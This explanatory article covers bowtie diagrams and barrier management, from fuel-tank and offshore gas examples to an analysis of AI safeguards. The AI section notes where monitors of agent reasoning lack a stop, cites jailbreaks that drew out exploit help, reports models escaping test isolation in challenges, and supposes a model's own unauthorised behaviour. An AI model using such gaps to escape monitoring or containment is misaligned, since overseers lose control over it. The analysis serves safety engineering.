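# Bowtie analysis and barrier management for AI risks

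## What is a bowtie diagram, and how is one drawn?

A bowtie diagram shows one unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and the harm that could follow on the right. Lines run from the causes to the event and spread out again towards the harm, which gives the diagram its bow tie shape. The safeguards that people rely on to prevent the event or the harm are drawn across these lines. Oil and gas companies put the diagram into regular use in the 1990s, mainly for major accidents such as fires and explosions. Aviation, defence and banking adopted it later, and researchers have since drawn bowties for the misuse of AI models and for loss of control over them. Barrier management is the accompanying work of specifying, checking and maintaining each safeguard in the diagram.

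### A fuel tank that overflows

The running example in *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a guide by the American Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the British Energy Institute, is a gasoline tank that a depot fills from a pipeline. The example is small enough to show every part of the diagram. In *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method*, Lewis and Smith (2010) describe drawing the diagram as a series of questions that a team answers in a fixed order.

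The team starts with the *hazard*, which is the activity, thing or state that could do harm and that people want to keep under control. In this case, it is the gasoline in the tank. A hazard need not be a fault, and this one will remain no matter how good the depot's safety record becomes, because the depot exists to store gasoline.

The *top event* is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Here, the tank overflows. Fuel is running down the outside, but it has not yet hurt anyone.

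The *threats* go to the left of the top event. Each is something that could cause the overflow by itself if no barrier stopped it. The level gauge may stick, so that the operators think the tank is half empty and keep pumping, or someone may order a delivery larger than the free space. The word "threat" does not imply malice. The *consequences* go to the right of the top event. The vapour may catch fire, or the fuel may run off the site into a river.

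The barriers go in next. *Preventive barriers* go on the left, between a threat and the top event. The depot has a high-level alarm with its own sensor, which prompts an operator to close the inlet valve, and an automatic trip that closes the valve if the level keeps rising. *Mitigating barriers* go on the right, between the top event and a consequence. The depot has a bund, which is a wall around the tank that holds any spill, and a system that covers spilled fuel with foam before it can ignite. CCPS and Energy Institute require a preventive barrier to be able to stop the sequence completely on its own, while a mitigating barrier need only reduce the damage. Many useful safeguards would fail that test, and the industry has written criteria for distinguishing them from barriers.

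| Threats | Preventive barriers | Top event | Mitigating barriers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks | Alarm and operator; automatic trip | Tank overflows | Bund; foam | Fire |
| Delivery exceeds free space | Alarm and operator; automatic trip | Tank overflows | Bund | Fuel reaches the river |

Either threat can lead to either consequence, whichever rows they are in, because every path runs through the same overflow.

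The next layer of the diagram shows how barriers can fail. An *escalation factor* is a condition that weakens or defeats a barrier; CCPS and Energy Institute prefer the term "degradation factor". For example, a technician might switch off the trip for maintenance and forget to switch it back on. A lock that holds the technician's key until the trip is live again could control that factor. The factor and its control go on a side branch that leads to the trip, and the control need not meet the criteria for a barrier. They are kept off the main line because, as CCPS and Energy Institute warn, crowding it with items that are not really barriers gives readers a false sense of security.

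Lewis and Smith go beyond the drawing and ask what tasks keep the trip working, who does them, how that person knows when and how to do them, and how anyone verifies that they were done. For the trip, the answers might be a monthly test, a named technician, a written procedure and a signed record. These answers connect the diagram to the daily running of the depot. Lewis and Smith think this separates the bowtie from older risk assessment tools, which tend to stop at estimating the level of risk.

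An analyst drafts the diagram after a hazard study and a site visit, then takes it to a workshop with people from operations, maintenance and management. Lewis and Smith stress the need for frank discussion, often with an independent facilitator, because the people who face the risk every day know which controls work and which exist mainly on paper. The team then freezes the diagram and reviews the list of tasks with those who carry them out. This process does not identify hazards, so the depot must already know that an overflowing tank is a concern.

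### Why the top event is not the harm

The top event, in the middle of the diagram, is usually a loss of control rather than the disaster that may follow, though newcomers often want to put the disaster there. CAA's *Top events*, a guidance page from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, gives the example of a driver losing control of a car on a busy motorway. This can happen for many reasons and end in many ways, some of them harmless. Putting the loss of control in the middle lets the diagram include all of these, whereas putting a crash there would limit the analysis to one chain of events. DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, uses an engine failure, after which the aircraft is in an unsafe state but has not had an accident, and need not have one if the remaining controls work.

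The tank example shows what goes wrong when the top event is placed too late or too early. If the top event is "fire kills workers", it comes too late, and the right side of the diagram is almost empty. The bund and the foam move to the left, where they look like ways of preventing the event, and the polluted river drops out because fuel can reach a river without any fire. If the top event is "level gauge sticks", it comes too early, because that is only one of the threats. The oversized delivery no longer fits in the diagram, since it causes an overflow without any fault in the gauge. The alarm and the trip now count as mitigation, although they could still keep the fuel in the tank.

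The CAA advises analysts to move the top event left or right if the diagram misses the part of the problem that interests them. Defining the top event too vaguely is a worse error than misplacing it. A top event called "tank failure" would cover both an overflow and a leak through a corroded floor, but barriers against one do almost nothing against the other. DASA recommends against merging events like these and accepts that a single hazard may need several bowties.

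### Fault trees and event trees

The bowtie is a simplified form of two older diagrams, and most disputes about what it can show go back to the simplification.

A fault tree explains how an unwanted event can come about. The analyst writes the event at the top of the page (hence "top event") and works downward through its causes, joining them with logic gates. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough. Under an AND gate all of them must occur together. For the tank:

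overflow = (gauge sticks OR delivery too large) AND alarm response fails AND trip fails

This expression gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the event. There are two here, each combining the failure of both barriers with either the stuck gauge or the oversized delivery. Given a probability for every basic failure, the analyst can use Boolean algebra to calculate the probability of the overflow, even if a component appears in several places in the tree. The logic must be strict for this to work. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, whose text Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces unchanged, requires the inputs to an OR gate to cover every possible cause of the event above. The standard acknowledges that analysts sometimes cannot tell whether they have found all the important pathways, in which case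 they cannot calculate the probability of the top event.

An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. At each control, the line splits into a branch where the control works and a branch where it fails. In an invented example, the tank overflows once in 100 years, the bund holds nine times in ten, and spilled fuel ignites one time in five whether or not the bund holds. The analyst multiplies the figures along each branch. A fire with fuel loose outside the bund has a yearly frequency of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or once in 5,000 years. The mildest outcome, fuel inside the bund and no fire, has a yearly frequency of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072. The frequencies of the four outcomes add up to the original 0.01. The standard stresses that each probability must be conditional. For the bund, this means the chance that it holds during an actual overflow, which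 may be lower than its success rate in routine tests.

### What the bowtie leaves out

The fault tree, turned on its side and joined to the event tree at the top event, forms the outline of a bowtie. Each tree loses different features when they are combined this way.

The right side of a bowtie shows only the branches that end in harm. Unlike an event tree, it leaves out the branch where the bund holds and nothing burns, as well as circumstances that affect the outcome but are not barriers, such as wind direction or whether the vapour ignites early or late.

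The loss on the left is more serious, because a bowtie cannot show that two causes are dangerous only in combination. IEC 31010, in the Standards Malaysia edition, states that a bowtie cannot depict causes that a fault tree would join with an AND gate. According to CCPS and Energy Institute, a bowtie does contain hidden logic: several threats pointing at one top event amount to an OR gate, and each barrier conceals an AND gate, since a threat gets past it only if the threat occurs and the barrier fails. This AND gate joins a threat to a barrier's failure, whereas IEC 31010 is referring to AND gates between causes.

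Suppose two pipelines feed the tank, which has room for either delivery alone but not both at once. Neither delivery is a threat as the method defines the word, because neither could cause the overflow by itself. The analyst can write "two deliveries at once" as a single threat, which is correct but hides the fact that stopping either delivery would prevent the overflow. Or the analyst can treat one delivery as the threat and a scheduling rule as the barrier, which works only if such a rule exists. This is a minor problem when there is only one combination. Where accidents come mostly from combinations, the left side of the bowtie becomes a list of bundled threats that doesn't show how the events in each bundle combine.

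In exchange, the bowtie shows information that fault trees and event trees were not designed to show, most importantly the escalation factors and the people responsible for each barrier. It also fits on one page, and an operator can read it without training in probability.

### Where the method came from

Nobody has settled who drew the first bowtie diagram. The earliest mention known to Lewis and Smith is an adaptation of 1979 course notes on hazard analysis from the chemical company ICI, presented by the University of Queensland. Another account credits Derek Viner, who was teaching at a college in Ballarat, Australia, that year.

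The method came into regular use later. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* says its original purpose was to develop safety cases in oil and gas, the documents in which an operator argues that an installation is safe enough to run. Iddir (2015), in *Bow tie*, and the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) both say Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Lewis and Smith write that Shell wanted assurance that suitable controls were in place throughout its worldwide operations. By the end of the decade, the method was common in many other companies.

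Accounts of the bowtie usually mention the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason published in 1990. It pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese standing one behind another. Each slice has holes that keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. CAA's *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology* presents the bowtie as a structure that illustrates this approach, and CCPS and Energy Institute write that the method builds on it. If the diagram was already in circulation in 1979, though, it probably did not originate with Reason's model, which more likely gave an existing drawing a memorable account of why barriers fail. Unlike the row of slices, the bowtie shows a separate set of barriers for each threat and each consequence.

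The Swiss cheese model was already familiar in aviation, which may have helped the industry adopt the bowtie. The CAA worked with industry experts on bowties for seven leading safety risks, its "significant seven". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now includes the method in its guidance on managing safety risk.

IEC's *Risk management* (2009), the first edition of IEC 31010, contains an example of a bowtie, so official recognition predates the often cited second edition. That edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2019), appeared in June of that year and classifies bow tie analysis as a technique for analysing controls. It places fault trees and event trees in a different group, for understanding consequences and likelihood.

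### A picture or a calculation

That filing reflects a division among users. Some use the bowtie as a picture that shows operators, managers and regulators what stands between a cause and a disaster. It succeeds if they notice a path with too little protection. The CAA regards this qualitative use as the main strength of the barrier approach, and Lewis and Smith say the method will not directly help readers who want an absolute level of risk.

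Others use the same diagram for calculations, attaching a frequency to each threat and a failure probability to each barrier, then multiplying along the path. Iddir's article is subtitled "a risk quantification method". But Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Limits to bow-tie quantification* advises readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude and says that reporting a probability of 7.56 × 10⁻⁵ would make little sense. IEC 31010 allows some quantification where the pathways are independent and the failure probabilities can be estimated, but notes that in many situations the pathways are not independent. It refers analysts who need numbers to fault and event trees or to layer of protection analysis, a simplified calculation for one cause and one consequence at a time.

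De Ruijter and Guldenmund (2016), in *The bowtie method*, reviewed the variants and proposed that people continue to use bowties both as pictures and for calculation, provided that they say which one they are using. This matters because the same defect affects the two differently. If one power supply feeds both the alarm and the trip, someone can add that missing fact to the picture as an escalation factor on each barrier, but the calculation will already have produced a figure that is too low.

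## What counts as a barrier in oil and gas, and how is it kept working?

A drilling contractor drew a bowtie for well control, the work of keeping oil and gas from escaping up a well, with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers. CCPS and Energy Institute reproduce the diagram to show what happens when a team has no rule for what counts as a barrier. Most of the 52 items were probably important, but CCPS and Energy Institute think the majority only supported a small number of actual barriers. Under their rules, a threat usually has one to five barriers.

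In *Are You as Safe as You Think You Are?*, Rowe and Shaw describe exercises in which they applied similar rules to existing bowties. In several cases, only two or three of the more than ten barriers on a line still counted. Some experienced engineers and managers said they now felt less sure that their facility was safe, although nothing at the facility had changed.

### Effective, independent and auditable

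In the words of CCPS and Energy Institute, a barrier must be "effective, independent, and auditable".

A preventive barrier is *effective* if it can stop the threat on its own. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) explains that the barrier has to be big enough, strong enough and fast enough. This excludes anything that only delays a threat or deals with part of it. Rowe and Shaw give the example of a carbon steel pipe that carries corrosive gas. Thicker steel only postpones a leak, and the chemicals that operators inject to slow the corrosion cannot hold gas in, so the steel and the chemicals together make one barrier.

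A mitigating barrier only has to reduce the harm. Manton and colleagues mention a water curtain against ammonia that might work in only half of all wind directions and reduce the impact by 70% when it works. If every wind direction is equally likely, the average reduction is 35%. A team may still show the curtain on the bowtie as a mitigating barrier if it is important enough.

*Independent* means that a barrier does not fail for the same reason as the threat or as another barrier on the same path. The depot's high-level alarm has its own sensor for this reason. If the alarm took its reading from the level gauge, a stuck gauge would both cause the overflow and keep the alarm from sounding. Rowe and Shaw do not count two types of flame detector connected to one control panel as two barriers, because a panel failure would disable both.

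CCPS and the Energy Institute are inconsistent about how strictly to apply this criterion. Their glossary rules out any "significant" common mode of failure, while their presentation slides rule out common failure modes altogether. Few sites could meet the stricter version, since the same managers and maintenance crew usually look after all the barriers. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers*, a conference abstract, warns that safety culture and management can create dependence between barriers that analysts normally treat as independent.

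A barrier is *auditable* if someone can check whether it works, ideally against a written performance standard. An expectation that operators will "stay alert" is not auditable because nobody can say what result would count as a failure. Norway's offshore safety regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, complains in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) of a widespread belief that anything that may help prevent an incident is a barrier. Companies that hold this belief find it hard to write requirements they can verify.

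### Detect, decide, act

Some barriers work simply by being there, like the bund around the tank. An active barrier has to respond to something, and CCPS and Energy Institute require it to contain a way to detect the problem, a way to decide what to do and a way to act.

Suppose that gas leaks from a compressor on an offshore platform. The leak is the top event, and an explosion is one possible consequence. The barrier works in this order:

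1. A detector near the compressor measures the concentration of gas in the air.
2. A logic controller compares the reading with a set limit and, if it is too high, sends a signal to close the shutdown valve.
3. The valve closes and cuts off the supply of gas to the compressor.

The detector, the controller and the valve together form one barrier, which fails if any of them fails. Even an accurate detector cannot stop gas from building up by itself, and the valve stays open until it receives a signal to close. A team that lists the three parts separately has counted one barrier three times. A second detector makes detection more reliable but does not add a barrier.

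The company could also connect the detector to an alarm in the control room and have an operator control the valve. The operator would then make the decision and be a necessary part of the barrier. Manton and colleagues sort barriers by who or what carries out each step, and suggest who might be responsible for each type.

| Barrier type | How it works | Example | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|---|
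| Passive hardware | By its presence | Bund or blast wall | Head of civil engineering |
| Continuous hardware | It runs all the time, so only the "act" step remains | Ventilation | Maintenance manager |
| Active hardware | Technology detects, decides and acts | Automatic gas shutdown | Head of instrumentation |
| Active hardware and human | People and technology share the steps | Alarm, after which an operator closes a valve | Unit operations manager |
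| Active human | People do all three, using equipment | Operator finds a leak on a round and closes a valve | Unit operations manager |

For passive and continuous barriers, the designer did the detecting and deciding in advance, when judging that the threat might arise.

### Why training, procedures and inspections usually stay off the main line

Training makes an operator more likely to close the right valve in time but does not itself close the valve, which is why Manton and colleagues put it on the side branch that protects a barrier from an escalation factor. *A Barrier Focused Approach* (2016), a guide by the oil and gas safety association Energy Safety Canada, gives the example of a worker who must recognise an alarm and switch off a piece of equipment. The worker's response is the control, while training, supervision and a written procedure support it. The Norwegian regulator likewise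 accepts that a procedure can help to describe what a barrier needs, but does not count it as part of the barrier.

Inspections usually belong on the side branch for the same reason. Wolters Kluwer (2022) takes a bowtie that lists a high-level trip, periodic inspection of its valve and the valve's overhaul as three barriers, and combines them into one. However, an inspection that includes a response can count as a barrier. For example, an operator who walks round the plant, finds a leak and shuts the line has detected the problem, decided what to do and acted.

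CCPS and the Energy Institute apply similar reasoning to "human error". Many older bowties show it as a threat, with "procedures" and "training" as its barriers. They advise the team to ask which barrier the error would defeat. The error then becomes an escalation factor on that barrier, and the team has to describe the mistake precisely enough to find a control for it.

These measures still matter when they are moved off the main line. The Buncefield fuel depot in England had the right kind of barrier, a switch to stop a tank from overfilling, but the maintenance supporting it failed. According to Manton and colleagues, workers took the switch out of service for maintenance a few months before the explosion of December 2005. When they returned it to service, they left it set, in effect, to respond to a low level of fuel instead of a very high one.

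Almost every barrier depends on training, maintenance and audits, so drawing them on every side branch would make the diagram unreadable. CCPS and the Energy Institute recommend leaving most of them to the company's safety management system and showing only those that are especially important to a particular barrier. For example, they would show competence management where an operator controls a chemical reaction that gives off heat.

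### Functions, elements and performance standards

Norwegian regulations have included a general requirement for barriers since 2002. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway explains how companies can meet it, starting with what a barrier has to achieve, which is the *barrier function*. The equipment, people and actions that carry out this function are the *barrier elements*. The regulator sums up their relationship in the question "Who does what with which equipment".

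For the leaking compressor, the overall function might be to reduce the risk of an explosion. This includes limiting the size and duration of the leak, which requires detecting it, isolating the leaking section, and lowering the pressure there because gas remains in the pipe after the valve closes. In the regulator's example, gas detection automatically shuts down production and disconnects possible ignition sources, and then a control room operator can release the remaining pressure. The control panel, the relief valves and the flare stack that takes the gas are technical elements. The operator is an organisational element, and starting the pressure release is an operational one.

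Breaking a function down like this also helps reveal shared parts. If the operator knows about the leak only from the detectors that trigger the automatic shutdown, a fault in those detectors could prevent both the shutdown and the pressure release. The two responses would then fail the independence criterion, even though they use different valves.

Each element needs verifiable requirements, which companies often collect in a performance standard. The regulator groups these requirements under three headings. *Functionality* is the element's effect on the course of events. *Integrity* is its ability to be in place and intact at all times. *Robustness* is its ability to withstand conditions somewhat different from those its designers expected and to survive the accident itself. A company normally bases the requirements on the most serious incident, such as the one that calls for the largest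 capacity or the fastest response.

The memorandum's appendix on security gives an example with a numerical requirement. The barrier function is to prevent unauthorised access to a facility. The technical elements include cameras, fences and alarms, and the organisational elements include guards. The guards must respond to an alarm, verify it and notify the police within two minutes. An inspector can test this by setting off an alarm without warning and timing the response. The regulator describes security as balanced when the measures delay an intruder for longer than the response takes. Two minutes would therefore be too long if an intruder could get through the fence and doors before the rest of the response was complete.

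The same example requires weekly training in handling aggressors. Here, training is a requirement that the guards must meet rather than a barrier. The regulator adds that attending a course is not always enough, and that the company must also assess what people can do.

A performance standard for the gas shutdown would need to state the gas concentration at which the detector must respond, how quickly the valve must close and how much gas may leak through the closed valve. Rowe and Shaw name the last two as measures of a shutdown valve's capacity. The regulator gives no general figures for them because performance requirements depend on the site and the incidents that could happen there.

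### Owners and tests

Manton and colleagues recommend recording one responsible role for each barrier, so that the site manager knows who must keep it working and an auditor knows whom to interview. The Norwegian regulator describes how responsibility for a barrier can be split between departments, with no one responsible for the whole. One department may own a critical valve, another its instruments and a third the pipeline. Each can report that its own part is in order even though no one has checked that the parts work together.

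Technical elements need inspection, maintenance and functional testing because some faults are hard to discover otherwise. For example, a pressure relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure, can stick closed, and Rowe and Shaw note that there may be no easy way to detect this. A valve that has never opened may be in perfect condition or useless.

The regulator suggests checking people and their actions through drills, tabletop exercises and reviews of real alarms. Real alarms are particularly useful because they show how people respond when they have not prepared for a test. The regulator's monitoring has found that some facilities fail to meet industry standards for selected barrier elements year after year, and that poor maintenance contributes, directly or indirectly, to a considerable share of safety-critical failures.

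Passive barriers also need attention. After the spill at Buncefield, burning gasoline melted the sealant between sections of the concrete bund, and fuel flowed out. The bund failed even though it was passive hardware, which Manton and colleagues generally rank as the strongest type of barrier.

### When a barrier is impaired

A barrier can be out of service while the plant is running, sometimes because someone has deliberately switched it off. For example, a technician working on the gas detector may override its signal to prevent a false shutdown. Until the technician removes the override, the automatic barrier does not work, however good the equipment is.

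CCPS and Energy Institute suggest marking the condition of each barrier on the bowtie with a colour. Green means the barrier is available and effective, yellow that it works below its intended level, red that it is unavailable, black that someone has deactivated it, and white that there is no current information. The colours make it easy to see when several barriers on the same path are weak at once. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway similarly warns that several small departures from requirements may be critical together.

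The review team then asks whether the threats or operating conditions have changed, what state the barriers are in, and whether it is safe to continue. If the plant keeps running, the team decides whether it needs immediate measures and which permanent repairs to make first. CCPS and the Energy Institute stress that updating the diagram does not itself reduce risk; someone has to repair a barrier, add a temporary one or stop the work.

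Under the Norwegian approach, a temporary measure must actually reduce risk for the same function and area as the missing barrier. During work on the gas detector, a person standing by the compressor with a portable detector and a radio link to the control room might meet this requirement if the operator there could close the valve in time, but an email asking staff to take extra care would not. Companies can agree on some of these measures in advance. CCPS and Energy Institute describe a Manual of Permitted Operations, which lists the barriers that must work before a given activity may begin. If one is impaired, workers must repair it or provide an equivalent before they start.

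Adding another permanent barrier is often a poor response to degraded ones. Manton and colleagues argue that several badly degraded barriers probably indicate a wider problem with maintenance, inspection and testing, and that a new barrier would likely deteriorate too.

Some practitioners would like a single score for each barrier. Rowe and Shaw propose this formula:

effectiveness = (strength + readiness) / criticality

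Strength includes capacity and current condition, while readiness includes complexity and the use of overrides. Criticality rises with the frequency of the threat and with how much the plant relies on the barrier. A barrier that gets zero for capacity, condition or overrides gets zero overall, which is sensible because no other merit can compensate for a barrier being switched off.

The rest of the formula is less convincing. Rowe and Shaw describe a pipe made of corrosion-resistant alloy as considerably better than a set of relief valves, yet the pipe scores 9.2 and the valves score 15. The pipe's individual ratings add up to 55 and the valves' to 45, but the formula divides each total by the barrier's criticality. The pipe has a criticality of 6, because corrosion is a constant threat, and the valves have a criticality of 3, so the valves get the higher score. CCPS and Energy Institute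 report that some companies tried numerical scoring and moved away from it. They prefer colours, partly because scoring takes a lot of time and people can manipulate the results.

### Can a person be a barrier?

CCPS and Energy Institute published their criteria in a series for techniques on which the industry may not yet agree. Practitioners still disagree, most clearly about whether people can be part of a barrier. Rowe and Shaw count only hardware as barriers. They put procedures, training and human interventions on the side branches, as controls that activate the hardware or keep it in good condition. CCPS and Energy Institute allow people to perform some or all of the steps in a barrier. *Standardization of barrier definitions* (2016), from the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP), has separate categories for hardware barriers, human barriers and management system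 elements.

The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway normally prefers passive barriers to active ones, and automatic barriers to those that need human intervention. It notes that technical systems are always ready and can process many signals quickly, whereas people may misread a complex situation or act too slowly. But it also notes that technical systems may cope badly with events their designers did not foresee, while people can recognise new patterns and adapt.

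Leaving people out altogether conflicts with Rowe and Shaw's own requirement that a barrier be complete, with detection, processing and action all present. If an operator has to press the button that closes a valve, the hardware alone is not complete, and a diagram that moves the operator to a side branch makes the barrier look more automatic than it is. The Norwegian regulator found a similar weakness in its audits, where companies had concentrated on technical elements and given too little attention to the people and actions their barriers needed. This was one reason for revising the memorandum in 2017.

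DNV's *Barrier management*, a page advertising the company's services, defines a barrier much more broadly, as "anything intentionally put in place to reduce the risk" of an undesirable event, and includes processes. DNV helped write the CCPS and Energy Institute book, whose criteria would exclude many things this definition covers.

Norwegian regulations also distinguish barriers from good design. They treat a design that avoids trouble in normal operation as a "safe and robust solution", and barriers as additional protection for when something starts to go wrong. The drilling contractor Helmerich & Payne (2026) describes the design rules as the rules for "sunny days". Under this distinction, the corrosion-resistant pipe that Rowe and Shaw call a barrier would probably be part of the design.

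Whether detection counts on its own depends on the definition of a barrier. In the Norwegian memorandum, one barrier function is to detect a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into a well during drilling. Crew members watch the volume of drilling mud and warn the driller. Closing the blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals the well, is a separate, later function. Under the CCPS and Energy Institute rule, detecting the kick is the first step of a barrier that also includes the driller's decision and the closing of the valves.

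## Which AI safeguards would qualify as barriers?

Many AI safeguards can reveal a problem but rely on someone or something else to stop it. Others can stop a problem, but only for certain users or in certain products.

A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts safeguards into five groups: limits on what a model knows, training that shapes its behaviour, detection paired with intervention, control of access, and help for outside defenders. The groups are based on technique, so they don't show which safeguards could stop a path on their own. The table below assesses this using the CCPS and Energy Institute criteria. The verdicts are original analysis and do not come from those organisations or any AI developer.

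| Safeguard | What it detects | Who or what decides | What acts | What it depends on | Possible audit | Verdict (own analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Documents on dangerous topics | Filter rules and classifiers | Software removes the documents | Finding the dangerous material; nobody supplying it later | Sample the remaining data; test the model's knowledge | Part of the design |
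| Refusal training | A harmful request | The model | The model declines | Unaltered weights; a recognisable request | Hidden tests and adaptive attacks | Barrier against misuse |
| Input and output classifiers | Harmful content | A second model | Software blocks the answer | Classifiers that suit the current model; full coverage of traffic | Planted requests in the live system | Barrier |
| Identity checks | An unverified or ineligible customer | Reviewer or automated check | Provider denies access | Genuine documents; secure accounts | Test applications; review of past approvals | Barrier against unvetted users |
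| Account suspension | A pattern of suspicious use | Automated review or staff | Provider closes the account | Flags from classifiers; enough time | Time from first flag to suspension | Barrier against slow misuse, if it has its own detector |
| Protection of model weights | Unauthorised access or copying | Access rules; security staff | Encryption; a blocked transfer | Control of keys and staff access | Authorised break-in attempt | Several barriers in one |
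| Isolation of test environments | Nothing, because it is passive | The designer, in advance | The boundary itself | Correct set-up; strength relative to the model | Automated boundary tests | Passive barrier |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Signs of unauthorised behaviour | Monitor model or staff | Nothing, unless it has a stop | Readable reasoning; complete records | Planted misbehaviour | Barrier only with a stop |
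| Shutdown | Nothing | Staff or a monitor | Software ends the work | Someone noticing in time | Unannounced drill | Part of a barrier |

### Filters, refusals and classifiers

Data filtering removes material such as pathogen engineering protocols before training begins. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine it with other approaches. Much of the dangerous material is also useful for work such as vaccine development, and a model may gain a dangerous ability by combining information from harmless documents. Filtering therefore does not meet the requirement that a barrier stop a threat on its own. It is closer to the corrosion-resistant pipe, which is part of the design. A filter that removed an ability completely would be better than a barrier because it would reduce the hazard itself.

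Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Detection, decision and action all happen inside the model, so the barrier is complete. Whether it is also independent depends on the threat. A malicious user does not normally control how the developer trained the model, so the barrier is normally independent of that threat. But if the threat is the model's own unauthorised behaviour, the barrier may not be independent, because faulty training could cause both the behaviour and the failure to refuse.

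Classifiers come closest to the automatic gas shutdown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable released model, describes a misuse monitor that works in this order:

1. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.
2. If it does, a second model decides which category of threat, if any, the answer belongs to.
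3. The system blocks the answer if it is high-risk.

For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears it. Under the oil and gas rules, all these parts count as one barrier, although a developer could present them as several layers of defence. Refusal training can count as another barrier, and OpenAI does it separately from training the classifiers so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

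### Checks on customers

An identity check can stop an unvetted person from using a restricted capability, but not a vetted customer who turns malicious or someone else using that customer's account. On a bowtie, these would be three separate threats, with the identity check on only the first threat's line.

The identity check matters most where the provider relaxes other safeguards for people who pass it. OpenAI offers verified security professionals a configuration called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that someone could use a software flaw in an attack. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. Monitoring continues for these users, but the identity check has replaced most of the protection that refusals gave.

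Account suspension comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause harm. OpenAI expects that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and suspension could interrupt that process. However, if a flag from the misuse monitor leads to the suspension, it is a second action based on the same detector and does not count as a separate barrier.

### Containing and stopping the model

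The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copied them could run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. A box labelled "weight security" would be too vague to audit, since it covers encryption, access rules, limits on outgoing traffic and staff who respond to alarms. The team would need to write down what each of these must do.

Isolation of a test environment is similar to the bund around the tank, except that it has to become stronger as models become more capable, whereas the bund's size depends only on the tank's volume. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the kinds of software used in its internal systems. Of 22 challenges, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one and Astra on ten. OpenAI says its security does not rest on these components, because further layers surround them. Even so, a test showing that the isolation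 contained Sol would be poor evidence that it would contain Astra.

Monitoring can be part of a barrier only if there is a way to stop what it detects. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, along with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In many cases, the system can automatically pause or end the conversation. But some requests through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for software developers, have no persistent identifier to connect them, so OpenAI can alert the customer but cannot automatically pause the conversation. For those requests, the monitor is only a detector unless the customer can act on the alert in time.

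Even a monitor that can intervene may be too slow to prevent harm, because it runs alongside the agent. For internal use, OpenAI's monitor pages staff who can stop the work. If neither a monitor nor a person is watching the agent, a shutdown switch lacks a means of detection, as the compressor's valve would without a gas detector.

### Red teaming and other supports

Under the oil and gas rules, red teaming, capability evaluations, interpretability research and governance frameworks mostly test barriers or help keep them working, but people who draw bowties for AI often put these measures on the main line as barriers.

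In red teaming, people or programs attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum discusses it as a way to assess safeguards and does not include it in the five groups. OpenAI searched for new *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and then changed the safeguards. This resembles a functional test followed by a repair. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Even red teaming on that scale improves users' protection only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds.

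A capability evaluation estimates what a model can do, and so how much protection it needs. Interpretability research studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. It can lead to a useful detector, such as the activation classifier, but does not itself block an answer. A governance framework assigns duties and sets thresholds, so it resembles the safety management system that CCPS and the Energy Institute mostly leave off the diagram.

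There is a good argument that an evaluation can be a barrier if a bad result blocks a release, just as an inspection round can be if it includes a response. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to go through "blocking alignment evaluations" before it makes them more widely available to its staff as coding agents. This meets the requirement to detect, decide and act, because the evaluation detects unsafe behaviour, the people responsible decide whether the result is acceptable, and the company withholds the model if it is not.

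An evaluation may instead lead to a release with more safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra reached the threshold, and OpenAI released it with limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The evaluation determined which barriers the model needed, but the protection had to come from those barriers.

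An evaluation that can block a model's release still has to detect dangerous capabilities accurately. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge involved in creating biological threats, with 80% as the threshold for concern. Astra scored 63%, but many of its answers were refusals, and counting them as correct raised the score to 90%. The unadjusted score treated refusing to answer the same as not knowing the answer. The company that wants to release the model may also set the threshold and judge the result, which makes the decision less independent.

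### What developers have measured

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still studying how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks. But developers publish results for particular tests, and those for Astra show how often its safeguards miss harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones.

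OpenAI tested refusal training on biology requests from synthetic data, red teaming and real use. It also used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Both tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place and counted both blocked answers and replies that gave no real help as refusals. The table converts the scores OpenAI reported into failure rates, treating each score as a proportion.

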